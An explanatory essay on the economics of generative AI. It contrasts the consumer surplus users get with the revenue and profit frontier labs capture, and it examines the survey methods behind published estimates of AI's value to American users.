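# The value of AI that its makers do not capture, and what it means for funding frontier development

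## Consumer surplus, revenue and profit

Generative AI tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude write text, answer questions and produce computer code on request. ChatGPT alone had more than a billion weekly users in August 2026, according to *Anthropic*, a profile of the company behind Claude by the investment researcher Sacra. Consumer surplus is the value a buyer gets from a good beyond the price paid for it. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* estimates the consumer surplus from these tools at $183 billion a year for American users as of July 2026. Those users pay far less than that to the frontier labs, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable models. The difference between what AI is worth to its users and what they pay its suppliers is the value-revenue gap.

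One argument is that money for building frontier models will eventually run out because the labs collect so little of the value they create. Judging this argument requires a few ideas from introductory economics, and most of the confusion in this area comes from mixing them up.

### Five users and two prices

Suppose five people use a chatbot. A programmer would pay at most $100 a month for it, a translator $40, a student $20, a home cook $5 and a hobby poet $1. These amounts, ordered from highest to lowest, form a demand curve, which shows how many people would buy the chatbot at any given price. The area under the curve is the chatbot's total value to the five users, here $166 a month.

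| User | Worth per month | Surplus if free | Surplus at $20 | Payment at $20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | $100 | $100 | $80 | $20 |
| Translator | $40 | $40 | $20 | $20 |
| Student | $20 | $20 | $0 | $20 |
| Cook | $5 | $5 | drops out | $0 |
| Poet | $1 | $1 | drops out | $0 |
| Total | $166 | $166 | $100 | $60 |

If the chatbot is free, the users keep the whole $166 of surplus and the company earns nothing. At $20 a month, the cook and the poet leave. The chatbot is worth exactly $20 to the student, who we assume stays but gains no surplus. Consumer surplus falls by $66. Of that, $60 goes to the company, and the other $6 is lost because the cook and the poet no longer use the chatbot. Economists call this lost $6 a deadweight loss. The remaining $100 of consumer surplus is also the company's value-revenue gap, since the three remaining customers value the product at $160 and pay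 $60.

A company with no rivals would earn more by charging $100 and selling only to the programmer than by charging $20, since two buyers at $40 bring in $80 and three at $20 bring in $60. At $100, consumer surplus would be zero and $66 of value would be lost. Competition usually prevents a company from charging this much.

In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) fit a curve of this kind to survey answers from about 1,900 American users and take the area under it. They asked each person whether a certain sum would be enough to give up AI tools for a month. This measures willingness to accept, the smallest payment for which a person would give up something they have. These answers already account for the price. The programmer with a $20 subscription would want $80 to go without the chatbot, not $100, because giving it up also saves the subscription fee.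 The researchers can therefore treat the stated sum as surplus rather than gross value.

### What the company keeps

Revenue is what customers pay before any costs are subtracted, so it is not the company's gain. Suppose the chatbot costs $2 a month per user to run, and the company spends $44 a month on developing the model, however many people use it. At a price of $20, three customers bring in $60 of revenue and cost $6 to serve. The remaining $54 is producer surplus, the seller's counterpart to consumer surplus, which is revenue minus the costs that vary with sales. Subtracting the $44 development cost leaves a profit of $10.

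The total value created, after all costs, is the users' $100 plus the company's $10, or $110. The capture share is the part of total value that the maker keeps as profit, in this case $10 out of $110, or about 9%.

Costs also weaken the case for giving the chatbot away. The poet gets $1 of value from a service that costs $2 to run, so serving the poet wastes $1. If the chatbot is free, users gain $166 and the company loses $54, for a total of $112. Charging $20 therefore destroys $2 of value once costs are counted, not $6. Total value is highest at a price of $2, the cost of serving one more person, but at that price the company cannot pay for the development of the model. This is an old problem with any product that is expensive to invent and cheap to supply.

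Discussions of AI most often compare user value with revenue, but the ratio between them doesn't show whether a company is profitable. In the example, consumer surplus is $100 and revenue is $60. The company captures 9% of the total surplus, which is its $10 profit divided by the $110 that it and its users gain together. Dividing revenue by the sum of revenue and consumer surplus gives 37.5%, which overstates the company's share because most of the revenue covers costs. If the development cost rose from $44 to $64, the company would lose $10 a month, while consumer surplus and revenue would stay the same.

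The capture share is also limited, because it doesn't show whether a company can cover its costs. Suppose the programmer comes to value the chatbot more, so that consumer surplus rises from $100 to $1,000 while the price stays at $20. The capture share falls from 9% to about 1%, but the company makes the same amount of money as before. A small share of a very large value can cover costs that a large share of a small value might not.

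Published comparisons for AI are between user value and revenue. In a newspaper article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson compare $97 billion of American consumer surplus in 2024 with roughly $7 billion of US revenue from the generative AI products of OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google. The comparison leaves out the four companies' costs. The later paper by Brynjolfsson and colleagues compares $172 billion of American surplus with $14.2 billion of revenue. The revenue figure comes from a July 2025 forecast by the research firm Gartner and is worldwide, so they treat it as an upper bound for the United States. They acknowledge that they leave out producer surplus, but still call the gap consistent with the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators captured around 3% of the social returns to major technologies.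 The direction may well be the same, but a ratio of surplus to revenue cannot confirm his estimate, because it measures something different from innovators' share of social returns.

Profit also depends on which charges are counted. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $17 billion and had operating expenses of $17.5 billion, for an operating loss of $567 million, according to its stock-market filing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Excluding share-based pay and some charges for matching employees' charitable donations, it had a positive margin of 15%. Including everything, even an accounting charge for the rising value of its convertible notes (debt that can turn into shares), it lost $23.3 billion. All three figures are correct, but the operating result is the nearest to the profit in the chatbot example. Share-based pay is a real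 cost to the existing owners, while the convertible-note charge took no cash out of the business.

### Why GDP leaves most of this out

Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the total value of everything a country produces in a year, as measured by prices. A free chatbot therefore adds nothing to the household consumption recorded in GDP, even if it is worth $166 a month, as in the example. When the company starts charging $20, GDP rises by $60, but the users and the company together are $2 worse off.

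Nakamura, Samuels and Soloveichik (2026), in *The Progression of "Free" Digital Content to AI*, a working paper of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, examine how the national accounts treat free AI services. If a soap maker's advertising funds such a service, the accounts record only the sale of the advertising slot. The soap maker counts the slot as a cost of selling soap, so the service enters GDP only as part of the value of the soap. The accounts don't record a household's use of the service. They don't record a business's use either, such as translating a customer's question, and recording it would not add to GDP directly because the service is then an intermediate input (something used up in making another product).

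To fix this, they treat free content as barter, in which users supply attention and personal data in return for content. The content enters the accounts at what it cost to produce. They treat the free version of a chatbot as marketing for the paid one. On this method, the free chatbot in the example would add as much as $54 to GDP, its full cost, if all five users were private households. That is still far below $166 because the method is designed to follow national accounting rules, not to measure how much people benefit.

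Nakamura and colleagues find that counting all free content, from newspapers and podcasts to web search and AI, raises American growth by 0.22 percentage points a year for 2022 to 2025, against 0.09 points for 1995 to 2022. They think AI probably explains the increase, but that inference is shaky because the result depends heavily on how fast the price of AI content falls. They put the decline at 41% a year, and half of that price index is based on research showing that the datasets used to train AI double in size every eight months. The size of training sets is at best a rough guide to what users get for free. The three economists call their estimates preliminary and their price assumptions strong.

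Other researchers propose a measure called GDP-B, which would be used alongside GDP and would count what people gain from new and free goods. In Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Q&A* (2025), Collis observes that the information technology sector has stayed at around 4 to 5% of the American economy for 40 years, while most of daily life moved onto computers. His colleague Sophia Kazinnik cautions that GDP-B counts only benefits and does not subtract harms such as lost privacy.

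For a company with bills to pay, however, conventional GDP is the more relevant measure, because a lab can spend the $60 but not the $166.

### How a frontier lab earns and spends

A lab's largest costs are for computing power, or compute, and they fall into two parts, much like the costs in the example. The first part is the cost of developing models, which does not depend on the number of customers. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* explains that labs run many smaller experiments before the final training run that produces the released model. The second part is the cost of inference, the computing needed to answer each query. Most software costs almost nothing to supply to one more person, but every chatbot answer uses time on expensive chips, so a lab's inference costs rise with its number of users.

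Using press reports, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that Anthropic had $4.5 billion in revenue and $9.7 billion in total costs in 2025. Inference cost $2.7 billion and compute for research and development cost $4.1 billion, leaving about $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. Customers paid $1.8 billion more than it cost to serve them, which is roughly the producer surplus, but the company lost $5.2 billion after all its costs.

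Whether such a loss is alarming depends on timing. Most of the development compute in 2025 went into models that the company would sell later, so setting it against 2025 revenue makes the existing products look less profitable than they are. But a lab that stops developing new models may soon have no buyers for its old ones, in which case development is more like a recurring expense than a one-time investment. One year's accounts are not enough to determine which description fits.

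Anthropic earned 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 from usage fees and the other 21% from subscriptions. According to Sacra, an individual subscription to Claude costs $20 a month on the basic paid plan and $100 or $200 on the larger ones, which is a crude way of charging programmers more than students. Software developers and businesses mostly pay by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word. Anthropic charges between $10 and $50 for a million tokens of output across three of its current models.

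An AI company loses money on free users unless someone else pays for them. OpenAI now shows ads on its free and $8-a-month tiers and takes a commission on purchases people make inside the chatbot, according to PYMNTS's *The Revenue Models Behind Today's Top AI Platforms*. In the example, advertising earns something from the cook and the poet without driving them away.

Labs differ even in how they count revenue. When a customer buys model access through a cloud platform such as Amazon's, OpenAI books only the cut it receives, while Anthropic books the full amount the customer pays. Epoch AI notes that this inflates Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's.

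The last source of money is investors, and the money they provide is not income. A lab that sells new shares gets cash now in exchange for a claim on later profits. Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round in May 2026. Labs need such large sums because they sign compute commitments, contracts to pay for computing capacity over future years, well before they know what demand will be. Anthropic's commitments stood at about $895 billion in early November 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic must pay much of what it has promised to cloud providers even if its customers use little, and that many of those customers can cut back or leave at short notice. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes planned infrastructure for the largest labs that costs far more than their current profits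 and possibly more than they can raise by themselves.

Investors recover their money from profits, or by selling their shares to someone who expects profits. The programmer's $80 of surplus doesn't help them unless the company finds a way to charge for some of it. If users receive most of the value, someone still has to pay to build the models. Users might pay more than they do now, or businesses and advertisers might make up the difference. Otherwise, investors and large technology companies have to keep supplying money in the hope of profits later. The danger is a funding pullback, which is a fall in the amount they supply or a sharp rise in the price they ask for it.

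## How economists put a value on free digital goods

The estimate that generative AI is worth $183 billion a year to American users comes from a survey method that economists developed for Facebook, search engines and other products without a price. Economists can estimate the demand curve for an ordinary good by observing how sales respond when its price changes, but they cannot do this for a product that has always been free. They can instead ask people how much money they would accept to give it up, put a price on the hours people spend with it, or add up what it costs to supply. These methods can produce values for the same product that differ by a factor of nearly ten.

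### Paying people to go without

In a choice experiment, researchers offer people randomly chosen sums to give up a good and infer its value from who accepts. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, ran one with almost 2,900 American Facebook users in the summers of 2016 and 2017. Each participant chose once between keeping Facebook and leaving it for a month in return for a stated sum between $1 and $1,000. This measures willingness to accept, or WTA, without asking anyone to name a figure. Because the researchers varied the sum at random, they could derive a demand curve for the whole group from the share of people who refused at each level. The median WTA is the sum that half of them would refuse.

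The researchers promised to carry out the decision of one participant in every 200, and they paid only after checking that the person had stayed off Facebook for the month. Participants therefore had no reason to bluff, because someone who would leave for $40 but turns down $50 misses out on the money. The median payment people required to give up Facebook for a month was $48.49 in 2016 and $37.76 in 2017. The 95% confidence intervals run from about $32 to $72 and from $27 to $52, so the drop could easily be due to chance.

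Students in a Dutch laboratory made similar choices about other apps. The median value they placed on a month's access was €536 for WhatsApp, €97 for Facebook, €59 for digital maps, less than €7 for Instagram and zero for Twitter. In interviews afterwards, they said they valued WhatsApp so highly because they relied on it to coordinate with family, friends and classmates.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked American internet users hypothetical questions about giving up whole categories of products, because researchers cannot easily stop someone from using every search engine for a year. They collected about 65,000 answers. The median person wanted $17,530 to go a year without search engines, $8,414 to go without email and $3,648 to go without maps. These amounts are high partly because many people need the services for their jobs and would have no substitute if they lost the whole category.

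As a check, the researchers ran a second exercise called best-worst scaling. A participant sees a short list of losses, such as a year without email or a year of earning $500 less, and picks the worst and the least bad. The researchers combine many such choices into a single ranking of the goods and the sums of money. The values from the two methods are strongly correlated (0.911), but the amounts differ widely.

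| Loss for one year | Median WTA, 2017 | Place in the best-worst ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Search engines | $17,530 | Between earning $500 and $1,000 less |
| Email | $8,414 | Between earning $500 and $1,000 less |
| Maps | $3,648 | Between earning $10 and $100 less |
| Video | $1,173 | Between earning $10 and $100 less |
| Online shopping | $842 | Between earning $100 and $500 less |
| Music | $168 | Between earning $10 and $100 less |

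### Why people ask for more than they would pay

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the best-worst results as closer to willingness to pay (WTP) than to willingness to accept (WTA). For search engines, WTP is the most income a person without them could give up to get them and be no worse off than before. WTA is the extra income that would make a person as well off without them as they are now with them. The two should be nearly equal for small purchases with good substitutes.

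People would pay much less to keep a search engine than they would ask for to give it up, partly because their budgets limit what they can pay. A student with $60 left at the end of the month can pay at most $60 for a search engine, however useful it is. The same student can ask for $1,460 a month, or $17,530 a year, to go without it, because nothing limits the amount. The gap is wider when a product has no close substitute, since making up for the loss takes a lot of other goods. People also tend to mind losing what they have more than they value gaining the same thing.

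When asked what they would pay for a free service, people may name a very low price in protest at the idea of a charge. Coyle and Nguyen (2023), in *Free Digital Products and Aggregate Economic Measurement*, cite a survey by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein in which the median Facebook user would accept $59 to give up the service but would pay only $1 to keep it. The $1 probably understates what the service is worth to that user, but Facebook probably could not have collected the full $59.

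The right measure depends on the question. WTA measures the loss of something people already have, so it fits cases where a government might ban a product or a supplier might go bankrupt. WTP is the better guide to whether to build something new or how much a company could charge. The choice matters a great deal for the value-revenue gap because revenue cannot exceed what users would pay. A gap based on WTA therefore includes some value that no supplier could turn into revenue. The amount is unclear because protest answers make surveyed WTP too low. For example, a user who offers $1 while a free version exists might pay $20 if every free version disappeared.

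### From survey answers to growth rates

GDP-B, the proposed supplement to GDP, turns answers like these into a growth rate. A product that didn't exist in the earlier year had no price then, so *GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) uses a reservation price, the lowest price at which nobody would buy the product. The product's arrival then counts as a price cut from that level.

The manuscript of *GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2023) works through the example of Facebook from 2003, just before its launch, to 2017. Its simpler method, which doesn't need the reservation price, multiplies the median willingness to accept (WTA) from both years of the experiment, $42.17 a month or $506.04 a year, by 202 million American users. This adds $102 billion to total income in 2017, raising it from $19.39 trillion to $19.49 trillion. Growth over the 14 years, after inflation,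 rises from 28.82% to 29.50%, an increase of 0.68 percentage points, or about 0.05 points a year.

The other method adds a term to growth that does use the reservation price:

(R − W) × N ÷ [G × (1 + P)]

R is the reservation price, about $2,790 a year in 2017 dollars, and W is the $506 median. N is the number of users. G is GDP in 2003, about $14.9 trillion in 2017 dollars. P is a price index very close to 1, so dividing by 1 + P is roughly dividing by two. The formula therefore takes the area of a triangle under a straight demand curve and compares it with GDP. Facebook now adds 1.54 points over the period, or 0.11 points a year, more than twice as much as before.

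The estimate depends on R, the sum at which nobody would keep Facebook, which cannot be observed. The economists fit a straight line to the share of people who kept Facebook at each sum and extended it until the share reached zero. They left out the offers of $1 and $1,000 so that a few careless answers at the extremes would not distort the line. With those offers included, the gain per user rises from $1,143 to $5,018. More than a fifth of participants valued a month of Facebook at over $1,000, so the lower estimate isn't obviously better.

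Any total has the same problem, because consumer surplus is the area under the whole demand curve and so depends on the average user's valuation, not the median. Corrigan, Alhabash and colleagues (2018), in *How much is social media worth?*, held three auctions in which the winners received real money for deactivating Facebook for up to a year. On average, users wanted more than $1,000 for the year, about twice the $506 median. The average reflects how much the heaviest users would lose, which the median ignores, but careless answers can also distort the average in a way they don't distort the median.

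*The Digital Welfare of Nations* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2023) applied the method on a much larger scale, with 39,717 Facebook users in 13 countries. The median WTA for a month without Facebook was $31, ranging from $11 in Romania to $57 in Norway. That makes Facebook worth $246 billion a year across the 13 countries. The paper then used best-worst scaling to value nine other products relative to Facebook, which brought the total to $2.52 trillion, about 6% of the countries' combined GDP. Only the Facebook portion, about a tenth of the total, comes from choices with money at stake. Four of the eight authors worked for Meta, which owns Facebook, and another had worked there during the research.

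### Hours and costs

Economists can also value free goods without asking people anything. Austan Goolsbee and Peter Klenow (2006) valued the internet by the time people spend on it. Even if a website is free, an hour online costs users the wages they could have earned in that time, so it costs high earners more. If high earners spend far fewer leisure hours online than low earners, demand is sensitive to this cost and the surplus is small, whereas similar hours imply a large surplus. Goolsbee and Klenow estimated the surplus at around 2% of full income (what people would have if they were paid for all of their time), or several thousand dollars per user.

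This assumes that the wage is the right price for an hour of leisure, which is doubtful for anyone who can't choose their working hours. A referee for the GDP-B article suggested a cruder calculation, multiplying Facebook's 202 million American users by 240 hours a year and a wage of $20 an hour. That gives almost $970 billion, against $102 billion from the choice experiments. But it measures the value of the time people spend on Facebook, not the surplus they get from it. If someone values their time at $20 an hour, an hour on Facebook that is worth $20 to them leaves them no better off. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that WTA answers already account for this, since people who think about giving up Facebook also think about the time they would get back.

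Time spent is an even worse guide to the value of a chatbot, because much of the benefit is time saved. A translator who finishes an hour's work in five minutes with a good chatbot uses it for less time than one who struggles all afternoon with a worse one, so counting hours makes the better chatbot look less valuable.

The barter approach of Nakamura, Samuels and Soloveichik values free content by what it costs to produce. Its main attraction is that the totals add up, because every dollar of free content corresponds to a dollar that somebody spent. Its weakness is that it assumes spending tracks value. As Brynjolfsson and colleagues note, following the economists Michael Spence and Bruce Owen, advertisers pay for the number of viewers, however much each one enjoys the content. A programme that a few people love can therefore earn less than one that many people barely watch. Advertising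 revenue also can't measure the value of Wikipedia, which carries no ads.

For funding AI, though, the cost figure is useful in a way that WTA isn't, because it is the amount someone has to pay.

### Answers with no money at stake

People who answer a hypothetical question lose nothing by exaggerating. Their answers may also be influenced by the sums in the question, a problem that survey researchers call anchoring. For Facebook, however, hypothetical questions seem to understate the value. Brynjolfsson (2025) reports in *GDP-B*, a conference talk, that people value Facebook more when the choice is real. Coyle and Nguyen offer some further reassurance. They surveyed 10,000 British people about 30 products in February 2020 and again in February 2021, with a smaller survey during the first Covid lockdown. The stated values often changed significantly as daily life changed, and the changes were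 plausible in direction and size.

A more serious worry is that the values don't add up. Coyle and Nguyen found that the value people put on social media in general differs from the sum of the values they put on each platform. Such surveys don't require the answers to fit within a person's income or the hours in their day. Early results in Brynjolfsson's talk put the surplus from 24 categories of digital goods at $900 a month, or $10,800 a year, well below the $17,530 that the median person in the 2017 survey wanted in return for giving up search engines alone.

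The length of time a question covers also affects the estimate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that, in hypothetical questions about Facebook, people valued a year at closer to ten times a month than twelve. If the same holds for other goods, multiplying a monthly value by twelve overstates the annual value by about a fifth.

The usual reply is that changes are more reliable than levels, because the growth rate is still right if people exaggerate by the same proportion every year. In an interview with the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, Avinash Collis makes a version of this argument about goods that people can't do without, such as healthcare, where respondents can't tell whether they would want $1 million or $10 million to give them up. The defence is reasonable for established products but fails for new ones, because the first change is from zero to the level itself, so any exaggeration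 in the level also exaggerates the growth.

All of this applies more strongly to chatbots than to social media. Researchers could check whether somebody had logged in to Facebook, but someone paid to give up ChatGPT can open Gemini instead, or read the AI-written answer at the top of a search page, and no single company can see all of that use. A trial in which people actually give up the service for money is therefore much harder to run for AI as a whole.

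### Habit and self-control

Willingness-to-accept (WTA) estimates rely on people being good judges of what they would miss. In a 2020 study, Hunt Allcott and co-authors tested this by paying Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Coyle and Nguyen report that afterwards the participants' well-being had improved and their demand for Facebook had fallen substantially. If a month away lowers the price people ask to give up Facebook, some of the original price probably reflected habit. Allcott and two colleagues later estimated that a lack of self-control accounts for 31% of social media use.

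However, the value of social media shouldn't be cut by the full 31%, because the minutes people regret are probably worth less to them than the rest, and some may have negative value. A high WTA can also be a sign of addiction. In Brynjolfsson's preliminary survey, the median value of tobacco was among the lowest of all products, but the average was high because smokers want a lot of money to stop.

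Some evidence points the other way. Coyle and Nguyen mention a study by Collis and Felix Eggers that found no effect of social media use on well-being. In the experiment on Meta's platform, about 400 people took the money and deactivated Facebook. Two years later, 92.7% of them were active users, compared with 92.9% of everyone else. One would expect this result if people had valued Facebook correctly all along, but also if they had relapsed.

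The objection probably applies less to chatbots. People open a chatbot to get something done and can stop when they have it, whereas a social media feed has no end. Companion chatbots, which people use for conversation and company, may be closer to social media. People can also become dependent on AI in a way that has little to do with self-control. A programmer who has stopped writing code by hand may want a large sum to give up AI, partly because the old skill has faded. The loss would be real, but AI would have caused some of it.

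### Products that people wish did not exist

Every method so far takes other people's behaviour as given. A student who puts a price on leaving Instagram imagines being the only one to leave. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues argue in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025) that valuing a product this way can get even the sign of consumer welfare wrong. They call something a product market trap if people use it because others do but would prefer that it didn't exist.

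*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) bases its argument on an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. The researchers first asked students how much money they would want to deactivate TikTok or Instagram by themselves for four weeks. Users wanted $55 on average for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. The researchers then told students that the other participants at their university would get the same request, and that some would presumably agree. The averages fell to $39 and $37, because a platform is worth less to users when fewer of their friends are on it.

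The last question was about switching the platform off for all participants at the university, the student included. Users were now willing to pay an average of $24 to have TikTok switched off and $6 for Instagram. People who didn't use the platforms would pay even more. When the researchers asked users why they stayed on a platform they wanted gone, the most common answer was fear of missing out.

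College students are not typical users, and four weeks without TikTok on one campus is very different from a world without it. The two measures also don't fully agree. In money terms, 60% of TikTok users valued the platform negatively, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. For Instagram, the figures were 46% and 57%. Still, the value of both platforms changes from positive to negative when everyone leaves together, and a survey about quitting alone would not detect this.

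The researchers also asked about Maps, an app without a social side, and found no trap. Only 5% of respondents would prefer a world without it. Most uses of a chatbot look more like Maps than like Instagram. A cook who asks for a recipe is no worse off when the neighbours do the same. On the whole, the objection should therefore apply less to chatbots.

It could still apply where people compete. A student whose classmates all write their essays with AI, or a job applicant competing with hundreds of polished AI-written letters, might want a large sum to give up the tool alone and yet be glad if everyone had to. In those cases the usual survey would overstate how much better off AI makes people, but not how much they would pay for it, because anyone who gave it up alone would be at a disadvantage.

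## Survey estimates of what chatbots are worth to users

The figure of $183 billion a year comes from answers to one yes-or-no question. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked American users of generative AI whether they would give up "all AI tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, or Copilot" for a month, starting the next morning, in return for a sum of money. Each person saw one amount, chosen at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500.

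Unlike the Facebook experiment, this survey put no money at stake. The questionnaire does not provide for paying respondents or checking that they stayed away from chatbots, although an economics blogger assumes in *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025) that money was at stake.

The researchers ran the survey in July 2025 and again in March 2026 on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. The samples matched the American adult population by age, gender and ethnicity, but the researchers excluded anyone who had never used generative AI. After removing careless respondents, they had 1,491 people in the first survey and 1,908 in the second. In the second, 44% said they used AI tools regularly, 41% occasionally and 15% only once or twice. ChatGPT was the most common tool (81%), ahead of Gemini (55%) and Claude (19%), and nearly half of respondents used AI for work.

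The question's wording is slightly uncertain, because the questionnaire in the appendix asks about giving up "any AI tool" while the main text uses "all AI tools". Someone who took the question to mean a single tool could switch to another, and so would accept less money to give it up.

### From answers to a total

To turn the answers into a demand curve, the researchers fit a logit, a standard S-shaped curve for yes-or-no choices, to the logarithm of the sum. In their notation, the share of people who accept p dollars is Λ(α + β ln p), where Λ is the logistic function, and the median is e^(−α/β). The same curve is easier to read when it describes the people who refuse:

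share refusing = 1 ÷ [1 + (p ÷ m)^β]

Here m is the median. At an offer of exactly m dollars, p ÷ m is 1 and half of the users refuse. The coefficient β describes how quickly refusals fall as the offer rises. The mean is the area under the curve up to the highest offer, and the national total follows from it:

mean = ∫₀⁵⁰⁰ 1 ÷ [1 + (p ÷ m)^β] dp

total = mean × number of users × 12

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
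|---|---|---|
| Mean value per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median value per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Share of adults who use generative AI | 48% | 56% |
| Users | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Total per year | $116.2 billion | $172.3 billion |

The share of adults who use AI comes from a separate national survey, the Real-Time Population Survey. It has run online since 2020 and has included questions on generative AI since August 2024 (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*). Brynjolfsson and colleagues multiply this share by the number of Americans aged 18 to 64, although their own sample includes older people. The total therefore leaves out everyone aged 65 and over and is too low.

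### The average user and the typical user

In March 2026, half of users would have given up every AI tool for a month for $11.48 or less. The mean was almost eleven times this median because a minority wanted hundreds of dollars. On the fitted curve, the 29% of users who would refuse $100 account for about 93% of the total value.

As with Facebook, a national total has to be calculated from the mean. Multiplying the median by the number of users would give only $16 billion a year. The median is a better guide to what AI is worth to a typical user, and it is lower than the median for Facebook, about $42 a month in the experiments of 2016 and 2017.

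The economist Paul Krugman wrote in 2026 that hardly any of AI's benefits reach regular Americans. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, replied that Krugman had basically ignored the gains to consumers, along with several other benefits. The survey partly supports both views. About 44% of adults under 65 don't use generative AI, and half of those who do would accept less than $140 a year to go without it. So around 70% of these adults gain little or nothing as consumers, even though the total gain is large.

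### Where the curve stops

The total depends heavily on the decision to stop counting at $500. The paper doesn't report β for this curve, but the mean and median together imply a value of about 0.41, and a regression in the appendix implies nearly the same slope. When β is below 1, the mean grows without limit as the cutoff rises. At 0.41, each time the offer doubles, at most a quarter of the people who were still refusing accept it, while the range of dollars doubles, so each doubling adds at least one and a half times as much to the mean as the one before. If β were above 1, the additions would eventually shrink and the mean would settle at a finite number.

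No real group of people has an infinite average valuation, of course. The trouble is that the curve can't show where the valuations end, so the researchers have to choose a stopping point. They use the highest sum they offered. Other stopping points give very different totals:

| Highest value counted | Mean per month | Total per year |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $65 | $89 billion |
| $400 | $106 | $147 billion |
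| $500 | $124.50 | $172 billion |
| $1,000 | $202 | $279 billion |

Only the $500 row comes from the paper. The others follow from the same formula, with a median of $11.48, a β of 0.41 and 115.3 million users.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the $500 cap conservative, since some people would clearly want more. The cap does lower the estimate, but the curve also fits poorly at the top. It predicts that 17.5% of users would refuse $500, while only 12% of respondents did. If refusals fell in a straight line from the fitted 24% at $200 to the observed 12% at $500, the mean would drop by about $7 and the total by about $9 billion. The poor fit matters more for estimates that extend beyond $500. Scaling down the curve between $500 and $1,000 to match the observed refusals lowers the total for a $1,000 cap from $279 billion to roughly $245 billion.

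The mean also depends heavily on a small number of people. If the researchers spread the seven sums evenly, about 270 people saw the $500 offer, and some 33 of them turned it down. The calculation assigns a value of exactly $500 a month to everyone who would refuse that offer. This group makes up 12% of users and contributes $60 of the $124.50 mean, or nearly half. A few of the 33 may have misread the question, or may refuse any offer of this kind because they don't believe it. Others may depend on AI for their living and need several thousand dollars to give it up. Yes-or-no answers don't show which explanation applies, and the paper gives no margin of error for the mean or the total. The sampling error on the 12% figure alone is about four percentage points in either direction.

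For these reasons, a range of roughly $100 billion to $250 billion fits the evidence better than the single figure of $172 billion, even setting aside doubts about answers to hypothetical questions.

### Who values AI most

The researchers also tested which characteristics go with a high valuation when the others stay the same. How often someone uses AI matters most by far.

| Characteristic | Difference in median value per month |
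|---|---|
| Regular rather than infrequent use | +$36.90 |
| Asian | +$19.40 |
| Male | +$9.40 |
| Uses AI for work | +$9.10 |
| One standard deviation older | +$6.00 |
| Has a paid subscription | +$2.90 |

People also value AI more if they use it for technical help, such as programming or data analysis, or to look up information, get practical guidance or express themselves. Using it for writing or making images has no significant effect. The figure for Asian respondents is less certain than the others because there were only 153 of them.

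Subscribers presumably like the product more than free users do, but the measured difference is small partly because these values are what remains after the subscription fee. A subscriber who pays $20 a month and wants $2.90 more than a similar free user to give up AI values it at about $23 more in total, most of which goes to the fee. The comparison also holds frequency of use constant, which removes much of what sets subscribers apart.

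College education made no significant difference, and neither did income once the researchers accounted for how people use AI. It also didn't matter whether someone used ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, or how many of these tools they used. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the average user may find it easy to replace one tool with another. If so, the $124.50 is the value of having some chatbot, and any particular one is worth much less. A user who would want $100 to give up all of them might want only a dollar or two to switch from one to another.

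### How much the value has grown

The underlying surveys support a slower rise than the steep and steady one that appears in the published totals of $97 billion, $116 billion, $172 billion and $183 billion.

The $97 billion estimate for 2024 comes from a newspaper article by Collis and Brynjolfsson. *Accounting for free goods in GDP* quotes their calculation, which multiplied $98 a month by 82 million users and 12 months. The $116 billion estimate for 2025 uses the same $98 with 98.8 million users, so the $19 billion increase comes entirely from the higher user count. Much of that increase is due to different estimates of adoption in late 2024 rather than growth. The article put the share of American adults who regularly use generative AI at 40% in late 2024, while the series in the later paper has 46% for November 2024. Using 46% with the $98 gives about $111 billion for 2024, which reduces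 the increase to $5 billion.

It is also unclear when the survey behind the $98 took place. The paper dates it to July 2025, but Collis's slides for a talk, *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI*, present the $98 as the result of a survey of 2,000 people at the end of 2024. The paper mentions a different survey from December 2024, with only 502 people and a median of $0.52. If that smaller survey is the better guide to 2024, the $97 billion is too high for that year.

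The slides also list the share of people who preferred to keep generative AI at each offer:

| Offer for one month | Share who kept AI |
|---|---|
| $1 | 56% |
| $3 | 51% |
| $7 | 47% |
| $20 | 42% |
| $55 | 28% |
| $150 | 28% |
| $400 | 12% |

The highest offer here is $400, not $500. Joining these points with straight lines and measuring the area up to $400 gives a mean of about $98, and a logit curve with the same cutoff gives almost the same figure. The median is just above $3, consistent with the paper's $3.39. Collis and the paper are therefore probably describing the same answers. If so, the rise from $98 to $124.50 partly reflects a change in the cutoff from $400 to $500. With a $400 cutoff for both, the mean rises to about $106, an increase of 9% instead of 27%.

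Brynjolfsson and colleagues also combine the July 2025 valuation with a 48% usage rate from early 2025, and acknowledge that the dates don't match precisely. Their chart shows 55% usage for August 2025, which would raise the mid-2025 total from $116 billion to $133 billion. With both changes, the total grows by about 11%, from $133 billion in mid-2025 to $147 billion in March 2026, compared with a published increase of almost 50%. If people instead gave the earlier answers at the end of 2024, the total rises by about a third in 15 months, from $111 billion to $147 billion.

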